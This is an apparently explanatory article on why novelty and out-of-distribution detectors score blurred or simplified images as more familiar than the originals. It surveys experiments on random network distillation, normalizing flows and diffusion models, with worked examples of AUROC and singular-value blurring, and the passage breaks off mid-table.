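# Why out-of-distribution detectors can be more confident on blurred images than on the originals

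## Novelty detectors and what blurring removes from an image

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, or novelty detector, scores how much an input differs from the detector's training data. Several detectors score a blurred copy of a familiar image as less novel than the original. Choi and Chung reported this in *Novelty Detection via Blurring* (2019) for two detectors that work on different principles. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg reported it in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) for a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators.

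An image classifier labels every picture it receives, even one unlike anything in its training data, and it can be highly confident in a wrong label. One remedy is an out-of-distribution detector, a second model that measures how familiar the input is so that the system can decline to answer when the input is too strange. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes this filtering as a safety use of generative models. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise says detectors are meant to find and reject unreliable predictions, and it reports that their success depends on the kind of artefact. With a classifier trained on red skin lesions, one detector caught red ink marks far better than black ones.

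Blur is an awkward artefact for such a guard to miss. It has ordinary causes, such as a lens out of focus, and it destroys detail that the classifier may need. If the novelty score falls as the detail goes, the worse picture passes more easily than the better one, and a stricter threshold turns away the sharp pictures first. (Whether a system ought to reject every blurred picture is a separate matter, since a slightly soft photograph of a dog is still plainly a photograph of a dog.)

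Crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, show what is at stake when a check on image quality fails. The system relies on cameras alone, and Tesla gave it a "degradation detection system" when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), investigators identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, the software either failed to detect glare, fog or dust that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation, and it wrote in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known their cars had met such conditions. NHTSA does not describe Tesla's detection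 system as an OOD detector, and the crashes are not evidence about why a novelty score would fall.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade a detector

The detector gives each image $x$ an uncertainty score, $u(x)$, which is higher for images it treats as more novel. When researchers call a detector "more confident" on one image than on another, they mean its score is lower. The system accepts images that score at or below a threshold and rejects the rest. Lowering the threshold rejects more OOD images but also more in-distribution ones, so researchers evaluate a detector either across all thresholds or at one agreed setting.

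In an example with ten images, five are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data, and they score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The other five are OOD and score 2.5, 5, 7, 8 and 9.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution image. The five OOD images and five in-distribution images make 25 pairs. The OOD image that scores 2.5 outscores two of the in-distribution images, the one that scores 5 outscores four, and the other three outscore all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

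The other common measure, TNR at 95% TPR, first sets the threshold so that the system accepts at least 95% of familiar images. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of familiar images the system accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of OOD images it rejects. With five familiar images, the system has to accept all five, which puts the threshold at 6. It rejects the OOD images at 7, 8 and 9, so the TNR is 0.6. A detector that assigned scores at random would get an AUROC of about 0.5 and a TNR of about 0.05.

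If the five OOD images are replaced with blurred copies of the five familiar ones, and each copy scores half a point less than its original (0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5), the AUROC drops to 0.40, or 10 pairs out of 25, and the TNR drops to zero. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is inverted. Every copy scored lower than its original, yet 0.40 looks like only a mild inversion. This is because AUROC compares random pairs, so differences between photographs can hide a shift that is consistent within each photograph. Comparing each image with its own blurred copy is a more sensitive test of the effect, while AUROC and TNR are closer to what a user of the detector would experience.

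### Where the score comes from

Many detectors start from a generative model, a network trained to imitate the distribution of its training images. Such a model often assigns every possible image a probability density, $p(x)$, called its likelihood, and the detector treats low likelihood as novel. Researchers usually quote the result in bits per dimension,

$$-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and a lower figure means a more likely image. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a gap of one bit per dimension, which sounds small, means that one density is $2^{3072}$ times the other. Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images. Nothing in that objective mentions any other image, so the density elsewhere depends on how the network happens to generalise. A density is also not a probability: as Nalisnick and colleagues point out,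 a probability comes only from integrating the density over some region of image space.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) estimates $p(x)$ using an encoder, which turns an image into a distribution over short codes, and a decoder, which turns a code into a distribution over images. Computing the exact likelihood would require summing over every possible code, so researchers use a lower bound instead. The VQ-VAE, one of the two detectors in Choi and Chung's first experiment, is a variant that replaces each piece of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list. Choi and Chung plotted its loss on test images and interpreted a lower loss as a higher likelihood.

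An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts pixel values one after another. It gives each value a probability conditional on the values before it, and the product of these probabilities is the exact likelihood of the image under the model.

A normalizing flow also gives an exact likelihood. It passes the image through an invertible function $h$ to a point $z$ of the same dimension, where the density $p_z$ is a simple one, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives

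$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(h(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the density at the point to which $h$ maps the image. The second measures how much $h$ stretches the space around the image, and more stretching means a higher likelihood. Glow, the model that Nalisnick and colleagues study most closely, is a flow.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise to images, and a network learns the direction in which the log-density rises fastest at each noise level. Karczewski and colleagues describe two established ways to get a likelihood from that network. One follows a deterministic path, the probability-flow ODE, from the image to pure noise and adds up the change in log-density along the way. The other computes a lower bound on the likelihood, as with a VAE. They also devised their own estimate for images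 that the model generates. On two models trained on small photographs, its correlation with the probability-flow value was 0.996 and 0.999, so the choice between these two estimates should make little difference to which generated images rank as more likely.

Reconstruction error can be used as an uncertainty score without estimating a density. An autoencoder compresses the image $x$ through a narrow layer and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$, and the score is the squared difference, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Ideally, a network trained on faces will rebuild a new face well and a lorry badly. The generative probabilistic novelty detector (GPND), which Choi and Chung use for comparison, is a similar method. It learns the surface on which the codes of the training images lie and scores an image by how far it departs from that surface.

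### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) is the second detector in Choi and Chung's first experiment and the basis of the correction they then proposed. Burda, Edwards and colleagues invented it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and used it to give a game-playing program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens (*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018).

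The method uses two networks. The target network $g$ starts with random weights and keeps them for good. The predictor network $f$ trains to reproduce the target's outputs on the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to make the total squared distance between the two networks' outputs as small as possible:

$$L(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - g(x_i) \rVert^2 .$$

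For a new image $x$ the uncertainty score is the copying error of the trained predictor,

$$u(x) = \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert^2 .$$

If the target maps an image to the pair of numbers (2, −1) and the predictor gives (1.5, −1), the score is 0.25. Real networks output far more than two numbers. In Choi and Chung's version the target is the first 33 layers of ResNet34, a standard image-classification architecture, with random weights in place of trained ones, and the predictor is the same stack with two further blocks on top. (Burda and colleagues use $f$ for the target, which can confuse anyone who reads both papers.)

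The target $g$ contains no knowledge of images. The method works, when it does, because a network trained by gradient descent copies $g$ well near its training examples and less well far from them. A good enough optimiser would find a predictor that matches $g$ everywhere, and then nothing would count as novel. To address this concern, Burda and colleagues ran a small test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed and varying how many showed the other digit. The error on unseen examples of that digit fell as its share of the training set rose, so the error does track familiarity. However, the test did not vary the simplicity of the test images, which changes when an image loses its detail.

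Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: scarce training data, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity for the task, and learning dynamics, meaning that training may stop short of the best available predictor. RND avoids errors from randomness and from an inadequate predictor, because its target is deterministic and the designer can choose one the predictor can represent. It does not remove errors from learning dynamics, so its score mixes unfamiliarity with whatever makes some outputs harder to learn than others.

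*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected squared error of RND equals, up to a constant factor, the variance of a deep ensemble, which is the disagreement among networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The proof covers the idealised case in which the networks are infinitely wide and the predictor and target share one architecture. Choi and Chung's networks have finite width, and their predictor is deeper than their target, so the theorem does not determine how their detector should respond to a blurred photograph.

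### Low and high frequencies, and three ways to blur

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes from place to place in an image. A clear sky or an evenly lit wall consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur, gravel and sharp edges also contain high ones. Ordinary blurring weakens the high frequencies and keeps the low ones.

The most familiar way to blur an image is with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using weights that follow a bell curve. A small one-dimensional version gives weight 1/2 to the pixel and 1/4 to each neighbour. In a row that alternates between 100 and 120, the fastest variation a row of pixels can hold, each pixel at 120 becomes 25 + 60 + 25 = 110 and each pixel at 100 becomes 30 + 50 + 30 = 110, so the texture disappears. In a steady ramp of 100, 110, 120, 130, the interior pixels do not change.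 A wider kernel removes slower variations too. Choi and Chung chose among kernels with sides of 1, 3 or 5 pixels.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) makes the frequencies explicit. It rewrites a channel, meaning the red, green or blue layer of a colour image, as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. For a channel of 32 × 32 pixels, the pattern with index $(p,q)$ has the value

$$\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)p}{64}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)q}{64}$$

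at row $m$ and column $n$, with both counts starting from zero. Index (0,0) is a flat field, and higher indices ripple faster. To blur, one sets some of the weights to zero and converts back. Choi and Chung discard the weights of smallest magnitude, whatever their frequency. In ordinary photographs those belong mostly to the fast ripples, so the result looks blurred.

Their main method is singular value decomposition (SVD), which also writes a channel $d$ as a sum of patterns but derives the patterns from the image itself:

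$$d = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sigma_t\, u_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_N > 0 .$$

Each $u_t$ is a unit vector with one number per row of the image, and each $v_t$ is a unit vector with one number per column. The $u_t$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_t$. The outer product $u_t v_t^{\top}$ is a pattern the size of the image, whose entry at row $m$, column $n$ is the $m$-th number of $u_t$ times the $n$-th number of $v_t$. The singular value $\sigma_t$ sets how strongly that pattern contributes. SVD blurring drops the last $K$ terms of the sum.

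Suppose a channel has the singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Because the patterns are perpendicular, the squares of all its pixel values add up to the squares of the singular values:

$$64 + 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 86 .$$

Setting $K=2$ removes the last two of the channel's five patterns but only 2 of its 86 units of squared energy, or 2.3%. Blurring can therefore remove much of an image's structure while causing little squared pixel error. Choi and Chung measure how much structure an image contains by its effective rank. Their first experiment removes much more than this example does. A 32 × 32 channel has at most 32 singular values, and they discard 28, leaving four patterns per channel. They prefer SVD to the DCT because 32 singular values give far fewer settings to search than 1,024 cosine weights.

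SVD truncation blurs photographs because their strongest patterns tend to be smooth, but it is not strictly a frequency filter. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 varies as fast as possible in both directions, yet it is a single outer product, so truncation leaves it unchanged while a Gaussian kernel removes it. A thin diagonal line, by contrast, has as many equal singular values as it has rows, so there are no weak terms for truncation to remove.

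### Two changes that resemble blurring

Shrinking an image and then enlarging it also removes detail, but the result depends on the enlargement method. Averaging adjacent pairs shrinks the ramp 100, 110, 120, 130 to 105, 125, and repeating each value enlarges it to 105, 105, 125, 125. The largest jump between neighbours doubles from 10 to 20. An image processed this way holds less information but has new hard edges. Smooth interpolation between the two averages would avoid most of this sharpening and come much closer to an ordinary blur.

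Lowering contrast moves every pixel value towards a middle grey. Nalisnick and colleagues call this "graying" and use 128 as the middle value. Halving the contrast of the row that alternates between 100 and 120 makes it alternate between 114 and 124. The texture is fainter, but turning the contrast back up would restore it, whereas the Gaussian kernel left a flat 110 from which the texture cannot be recovered. Blurring and lowering contrast both reduce the variance of the pixel values, so an experiment on lowered contrast cannot by itself show that a detector's score changes because detail is lost.

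Researchers who test classifiers already treat blur and contrast changes separately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs that includes defocus blur and altered contrast as separate corruptions. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), distinguishes blur caused by poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera approaching its subject. It also reports that results from corrupted 32 × 32 pixel images did not predict how well classifiers withstood the same corruptions on larger images. This finding concerns classifiers, but it may matter for novelty detectors too, because most of the early evidence on how blur affects them comes from 32 × 32 images.

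### The image collections

Five collections recur in this research:

- **CIFAR-10** holds small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, such as dogs, horses and trucks.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) holds close crops of the digits on house fronts.
- **LSUN** holds photographs of scenes, among them bedrooms, kitchens and churches.
- **TinyImageNet** is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, with 200 categories of object and animal.
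- **CelebA** holds photographs of celebrities' faces.

In a pair such as CIFAR-10 : SVHN, the detector was trained on the first dataset, and the second supplied the OOD images. Choi and Chung resized all images to 32 × 32 pixels and cut the larger training sets to 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are already that size, but TinyImageNet images are 64 × 64, so resizing packs their detail into a quarter of the pixels. This may account for part of any difference in smoothness between datasets. The label "OOD" refers only to the dataset an image comes from, so a TinyImageNet picture of a dog counts as OOD for a detector trained on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 also contains dogs.

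## Experiments that blur or simplify an image and measure the score again

Two collections of photographs differ in subject, lighting, camera and much else, so a gap between their average scores has many possible causes. Blurring a photograph and scoring it again rules out most of these causes, because the subject stays the same and little besides the detail changes. Four groups have run such experiments, on detectors ranging from random network distillation to a diffusion model. In all four, removing detail moved the score towards "familiar".

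### Truncated singular values and added noise

Choi and Chung trained a VQ-VAE and an RND detector on CIFAR-10. They scored the test images both unaltered and with $K=28$ singular values removed from each colour channel. This leaves four patterns per channel, which take only 240 numbers to specify, compared with 1,024 for the original channel.

The VQ-VAE had a lower loss on the truncated copies than on the originals, though Choi and Chung give no averages. For RND they also tracked the mean score during training, and it stayed lower for the blurred copies than for the originals throughout. So the effect does not come from overfitting late in training, and neither stopping earlier nor training longer removes it.

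An appendix gives RND's average scores, together with a second test in which Choi and Chung added noise to the images instead of removing detail:

| Test images | Mean uncertainty (× 10⁻⁵) | Change from originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.631 | |
| Blurred | 5.190 | −7.8% |
| Noise at 5% of the image's norm | 5.648 | +0.3% |
| Noise at 10% | 5.795 | +2.9% |
| Noise at 15% | 6.051 | +7.5% |
| Noise at 20% | 6.437 | +14.3% |

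To make the noise, they drew a random Gaussian vector $z$ with one entry per pixel value and subtracted the part of it that points along the image $x$:

$$z_{\text{orth}} = z - \frac{z^{\top}x}{x^{\top}x}\,x .$$

They then scaled the remainder to between 5% and 20% of the image's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The subtraction changes very little, because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given image, with a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%. The test in effect adds ordinary grain to the image.

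The noise figures are the lowest of 20 runs at each strength, the choice least favourable to the claim that noise raises the score. The score still rose at every strength, which rules out one explanation, that RND gives a lower score to any altered image.

A less dull explanation survives. Truncation always lowers an image's norm, because the patterns it removes are perpendicular to the ones it keeps. Perpendicular noise always raises the norm. If $r$ is the removed part and the noise has a fraction $\alpha$ of the image's norm, then

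$$\|x_{\text{blurred}}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - \|r\|^2, \qquad \|x_{\text{noisy}}\|^2 = (1+\alpha^2)\,\|x\|^2 .$$

If the four surviving patterns hold 96% of an image's squared energy, the blurred copy differs from the original by 20% of the original's norm, the same distance as the copy with the strongest noise. The blurred copy's norm is 2% lower than the original's, while the noisy copy's is 2% higher. A detector whose score simply increased with the norm would therefore reproduce every sign in the table without responding to detail. Rescaling each blurred copy to the norm of its original would test this, but Choi and Chung report no such control. They also describe the noise as orthogonal to blurring, although the formula makes it orthogonal to the image.

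Choi and Chung also don't report the spread of the original and blurred scores, or how many photographs scored lower after blurring. The 8% shift in the mean could therefore come from a small drop in nearly every image's score, or from large drops in some and rises in others. The appendix does not restate $K$ for the blurred row either, though the main experiment uses 28.

### Random noise averaged into blocks

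A detector might respond to the subject of a photograph even when the photograph is blurred. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, ruled this out by using images with no subject. They filled 32 × 32 colour images with uniform random values, divided each image into square blocks, and gave every pixel in a block the block's average colour. The blocks had sides of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, so the images ranged from pure static to a single flat colour.

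They then measured the likelihood of these images under Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose at every step. PixelCNN++, an improved version of the autoregressive PixelCNN, gave a similar result.

Serrà and colleagues report PixelCNN++'s average scores on related sets of images in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Unpooled noise averages 8.22 bits, slightly worse than the 8 bits of a model that treats all 256 pixel values as equally likely. CIFAR-10's test photographs average 2.21 bits, and images of a single random colour average 0.25. A sequence from noise to flat colour therefore starts far below real photographs in likelihood and ends well above them.

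Serrà and colleagues reason that the pooling factor is the only difference between the images, and that image complexity must therefore play a major role in the likelihood. The first half of this is true, but the pooling factor controls several things at once. Averaging $k \times k$ independent values divides their standard deviation by $k$. It also limits the rank of each channel, since an image made of $32/k$ rows of blocks has at most $32/k$ different rows of pixels. For values between 0 and 255, the arithmetic gives:

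| Block side | Independent values per channel | Standard deviation of block values | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 73.9 | 32 |
| 2 | 256 | 37.0 | 16 |
| 4 | 64 | 18.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 9.2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |

By the end of the sequence, the images are simple and low in contrast, all close to the same middle grey. Serrà and colleagues describe no step that restores the contrast, so their test cannot separate the effect of losing detail from that of losing contrast. It does show that the likelihood can rise without photographic content or a gentle blur, since repeating the averaged values leaves hard edges between blocks.

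### The same photographs made simpler and more complex

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, made simpler and more complex versions of 1,024 photographs chosen at random from the CIFAR-10 test set. To simplify an image, they pooled it into blocks, as Serrà and colleagues had done with noise. To complicate it, they added between 1 and 32 patches of weak random noise at random places. Each patch was 4 × 4 pixels, so the patches covered at most half the image. They measured complexity as the length of each image after lossless JPEG2000 compression, divided by the number of pixel values.

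They ran the test on five flow architectures trained on CIFAR-10. Besides Glow these were:

- CV-Glow, a version of Glow that stretches space by the same amount for every image
- iResNet and ResFlow, which limit how sharply the mapping can stretch
- IDF, which maps whole-number pixel values to whole-number codes and does not stretch space at all

Osada and colleagues looked separately at the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood, the log-density at the image's point $z$ and the stretching, or volume, term. For the first they plotted the distance of $z$ from the origin, because under a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions

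$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi ,$$

so points nearer the origin are denser. A typical CIFAR-10 image lands at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$. If simplifying the image pulled its point in to a distance of 50, the log-density would rise by about 286, which works out at 0.13 bits per dimension.

The distance shrank as complexity fell in all five architectures, both for the altered photographs and in a repeat of the pooled-noise test. In Glow, iResNet and ResFlow, where the volume term can vary, that term rose as complexity fell, so both parts of the likelihood are higher for simpler images. In CV-Glow and IDF the volume term is constant, so the whole change comes from $\log p(z)$. CV-Glow's distances for complex images were so large that Osada and colleagues capped the distance axis of its plots at 100, which left out the points for unpooled noise and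 for noise in 2 × 2 blocks.

This is better evidence than pooled noise for what happens to photographs. The movement in both directions is unlikely to be an accident of the pooling procedure, and testing five architectures makes the result hard to attribute to one design. However, the results are scatter plots of distance and volume, with no table of how much the likelihood of a given photograph changed. For IDF, whose codes do not follow a Gaussian, distance from the origin is only a rough substitute for density. The two alterations are also not opposites, since pooling acts on the whole picture and adds hard edges, while the patches leave much of it untouched.

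### Blurred faces in a diffusion model

All the experiments so far used images of 32 × 32 pixels. Karczewski and colleagues moved to FFHQ-256, a collection of 256 × 256 face photographs, each with 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. They used a published diffusion model trained on these faces and blurred test images at strengths $\sigma$ of 0 (no blur), 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, with 192 images at each strength and 1,344 in total.

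Likelihood always rose with blurring, and Karczewski and colleagues describe the rise as proportional to the strength of the blur. Of the four tests, this one addresses the question most directly, because it applies an ordinary blur to real photographs in steps, without adding block edges or noise.

They also compressed the images as PNG files, a lossless format, and compared file size with log-likelihood. Smaller files had higher likelihood, with a correlation of 0.97 in magnitude. The blur itself produces much of this correlation, because the 1,344 images include all seven levels of blur, and blurring makes the file smaller and the likelihood higher. Suppose that 97% of the variance in each quantity lay between the blur levels and that the averages for the seven levels fell on a straight line. The correlation across all the images would be 0.97 in magnitude even if file size and likelihood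 were unrelated among the sharp faces alone.

Later work from the same group partly fills this gap. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) studied images generated, without added blur, by EDM2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs at 512 × 512 pixels. The negative log-density again rose with PNG size, with a correlation of up to 84%. The relation therefore also holds when nobody has manipulated the detail, though it is somewhat weaker.

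EDM2 works on a compressed code for each image, so the 84% correlation is between the density of that code and the file size of the decoded picture. The correlation was strongest partway through the noising process, where the signal had about 2.7 times the power of the noise, and weaker for nearly noise-free codes. A detector that used only the likelihood of the clean image would therefore track detail less closely than the 84% suggests.

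Later studies report related results for other models and data. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), resampled recordings of the brain's electrical activity received higher likelihoods than the originals, with the most severe resampling receiving the highest. Among the unaltered recordings, completely flat segments received the highest likelihoods. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the link between likelihood and complexity for rectified flow, a relative of the diffusion model, but the evidence is a correlation across held-out images, not a comparison with altered copies. This later evidence all concerns likelihoods, so the controlled evidence for RND in these studies is still limited to Choi and Chung's one detector on one collection of small images.

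### Searching for the images a model considers most likely

Instead of removing detail and watching the density, one can raise the density and watch the detail. Karczewski and colleagues did this in the same paper as the face experiment. A diffusion model normally generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps, with a little fresh randomness at each one. Their high-density sampler follows this procedure down to a chosen noise level. From there it drops the randomness and follows the deterministic part alone:

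$$dy_s = \left( f(s)\,y_s - g^2(s)\,\nabla \log p_s(y_s) \right) ds .$$

Here $y_s$ is the image at noise level $s$, the functions $f$ and $g$ come from the noise schedule, and $\nabla \log p_s$ is the direction, learned by the network, in which probability density increases fastest. If the data followed a Gaussian distribution, this path would end, up to a very small error, at the most probable clean image given the noisy starting point. Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the method is approximate, and Karczewski and colleagues had to check it by experiment.

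On CIFAR-10 they compared each high-density image with 512 ordinary samples generated from the same noisy starting point. None of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood at any of the noise levels they tried. On the face model, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension and the high-density images reached −4.01. (Lower values mean higher likelihood, and they can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) The corresponding figures were 0.77 and −1.15 for a model of church photographs, and 3.16 and −2.74 for one trained on small ImageNet pictures.

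When the sampler dropped the randomness early, at a high noise level, it tended to produce blank images. At moderate levels it produced what look like cartoon drawings, with flat areas of colour and clean outlines, and at low levels it produced blurry photographs. On the high-resolution models, the blurry images had the highest likelihood. According to Karczewski and colleagues, the training collections contained no cartoons, so the model had not learned to favour them from examples. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, behaved similarly, even with "A photo of" in front of every prompt.

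This is a worse problem for using likelihood as a novelty score than the blurring result alone, which shows that a degraded copy can outrank its original. The search found images at the very top of the ranking that no one would call good examples of the training data and that ordinary sampling from the model practically never produces.

The search has a weakness as evidence about detail, which is that a high-density image can differ from an ordinary one in content as well as smoothness. The group's 2025 work gives finer control. Its method, Density Guidance, lets the user set the rate $b_t$ at which the log-density should change as generation proceeds. If $u_t$ is the model's usual direction of travel, the smallest alteration that achieves the chosen rate is

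$$\tilde{u}_t = u_t + \frac{\operatorname{div} u_t + b_t}{\|\nabla \log p_t\|^2}\,\nabla \log p_t .$$

The divergence, $\operatorname{div} u_t$, measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. The log-density changes at the rate $-\operatorname{div} u_t$ along the usual path, so setting $b_t = -\operatorname{div} u_t$ removes the correction and gives the ordinary sampler. Other values of $b_t$ move the image up or down the slope of the log-density.

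Karczewski and colleagues generated versions of one picture at different densities, using the same noise and the same prompt or category each time. Versions with higher density were smoother and had less texture, but the scene stayed recognisably the same. The researchers kept the target density within the range of ordinary samples because targets beyond that range produce nonsense.

They also examined an older trick, shrinking the starting noise towards zero before generating an image. Earlier researchers had noticed that this reduces detail while preserving the content. Karczewski and colleagues worked out a condition under which a small step of this kind must also raise the log-density of the finished image. This condition held for 97% of the starting points they tried on a CIFAR-10 model and for all of them on EDM2, so smoothing an image this way will nearly always raise its likelihood.

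A model generated these images, so they aren't direct evidence of how a detector would score photographs. But they make it hard to argue that blurred photographs score well only because of a quirk in the blurring software.

### Frequency, contrast, norm and rank

Removing detail from an image changes its score, and adding noise changes it in the opposite direction. The cause is much less clear, because each manipulation alters several properties of the image at once.

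Contrast and norm are tied by simple algebra. For an image with $D$ pixel values, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\|x\|^2 = D\,(\mu^2 + s^2).$$

Block averaging keeps an image's mean the same but lowers its standard deviation, so the norm also falls. Ordinary blur does the same, apart from small effects at the borders. Added noise raises both the standard deviation and the norm. In every experiment above that alters an existing image, less detail therefore comes with lower contrast and a smaller norm, and the scores alone can't show which of the three the detector is sensitive to.

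One test could control for both contrast and norm. After blurring the image, the experimenter would stretch its pixel values about their mean until the standard deviation matched the original's. By the formula above, the norm would then match too. If the blurred copy still scored as more familiar than the original, contrast and norm could not fully explain the difference. None of the four groups reports this test. It requires little computation, although some stretched values may fall outside the permitted range of 0 to 255 and need clipping.

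Frequency and rank are harder to separate because heavy blurring inevitably lowers the effective rank too. An image built only from the $m$ lowest frequencies along its rows and the $m$ lowest along its columns has a rank of at most $m$. But a low-rank image can still contain high frequencies, as does the checkerboard that truncation leaves unchanged. Vertical stripes also have a rank of one, however fine they are.

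Striped images therefore make it possible to vary frequency alone. Suppose one image has stripes one pixel wide and another has stripes eight pixels wide, both alternating between the same two greys. The images have the same contrast, norm and rank, and a compressor can store either in very few bytes because both patterns repeat exactly. If a detector trained on photographs gave the broad stripes a much lower score than the fine ones, then frequency would matter in its own right, and neither compressed size nor effective rank could fully account for the effect. The four groups' papers do not include this comparison. Its results might also reveal little about blurred faces, because striped images are so unlike photographs that a detector might respond to them differently.

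## Comparisons between datasets and the image statistics that follow the score

Comparisons between datasets show that a detector's tendency to score less detailed images as more familiar can outweigh a change of subject. Several detectors trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles score images of house numbers, which have less detail, as more familiar than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

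The datasets also differ widely in texture, contrast and compressed size, so comparing them may show which of these properties the score follows. But their images were also shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels in different ways, which makes this evidence harder to interpret than the evidence from blurred copies.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of images outside the training set. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while the house numbers in SVHN averaged 2.389, and fewer bits mean higher likelihood. The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image.

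A few odd images did not cause this, because the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay above CIFAR-10's. SVHN stayed ahead throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. PixelCNN and a VAE inverted the same pair. Glow also inverted others:

- Trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it gave a higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST.
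- Trained on the faces of CelebA, it gave a higher likelihood to SVHN.
- Trained on ImageNet, it gave a higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 categories). The gap was large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

The problem disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. So the error is not simply a failure to distinguish the two datasets, which would appear in both directions.

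Nalisnick and colleagues also report how many bits each OOD collection takes under a model trained on that collection. With this figure the gap can be split into two parts:

| Average bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN as OOD | FashionMNIST model, MNIST as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own test images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| The OOD images | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| The OOD images under a model trained on them | 2.057 | 1.262 |
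| Extra bits due to the wrong training data | 0.332 | 0.571 |

House numbers take 0.332 bits more under the CIFAR-10 model than under a model trained on house numbers. This penalty for unfamiliarity has the right sign, but it is too small to make up for the difference between the datasets. When each dataset has its own model, house numbers take 1.407 bits fewer than CIFAR-10 photographs, and the penalty cancels less than a quarter of that advantage. In the reverse pairing, the penalty and the dataset difference add up, because the house-number model was not trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and they take more bits even under their own model. The split is rough because the networks were trained separately, but the two parts are far from equal in both columns.

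Not every density model inverts this pair. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) lists published results for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. Glow and PixelCNN++ have an AUROC of 0.083, while an energy-based model, which outputs an unnormalised log-density, has 0.63. That is a poor result but still above 0.5, so the inversion depends partly on the kind of model and how it was trained.

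### How random network distillation ranks the collections

Choi and Chung tested plain RND, with no blurred images in its training, on twelve pairs of collections. The AUROC figures are averages over two random seeds:

| Trained on | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | | | 0.941 | 0.923 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.079 | 0.184 | 0.213 | | |
| LSUN | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.467 | | |
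| CelebA | 0.410 | 0.743 | 0.741 | | |

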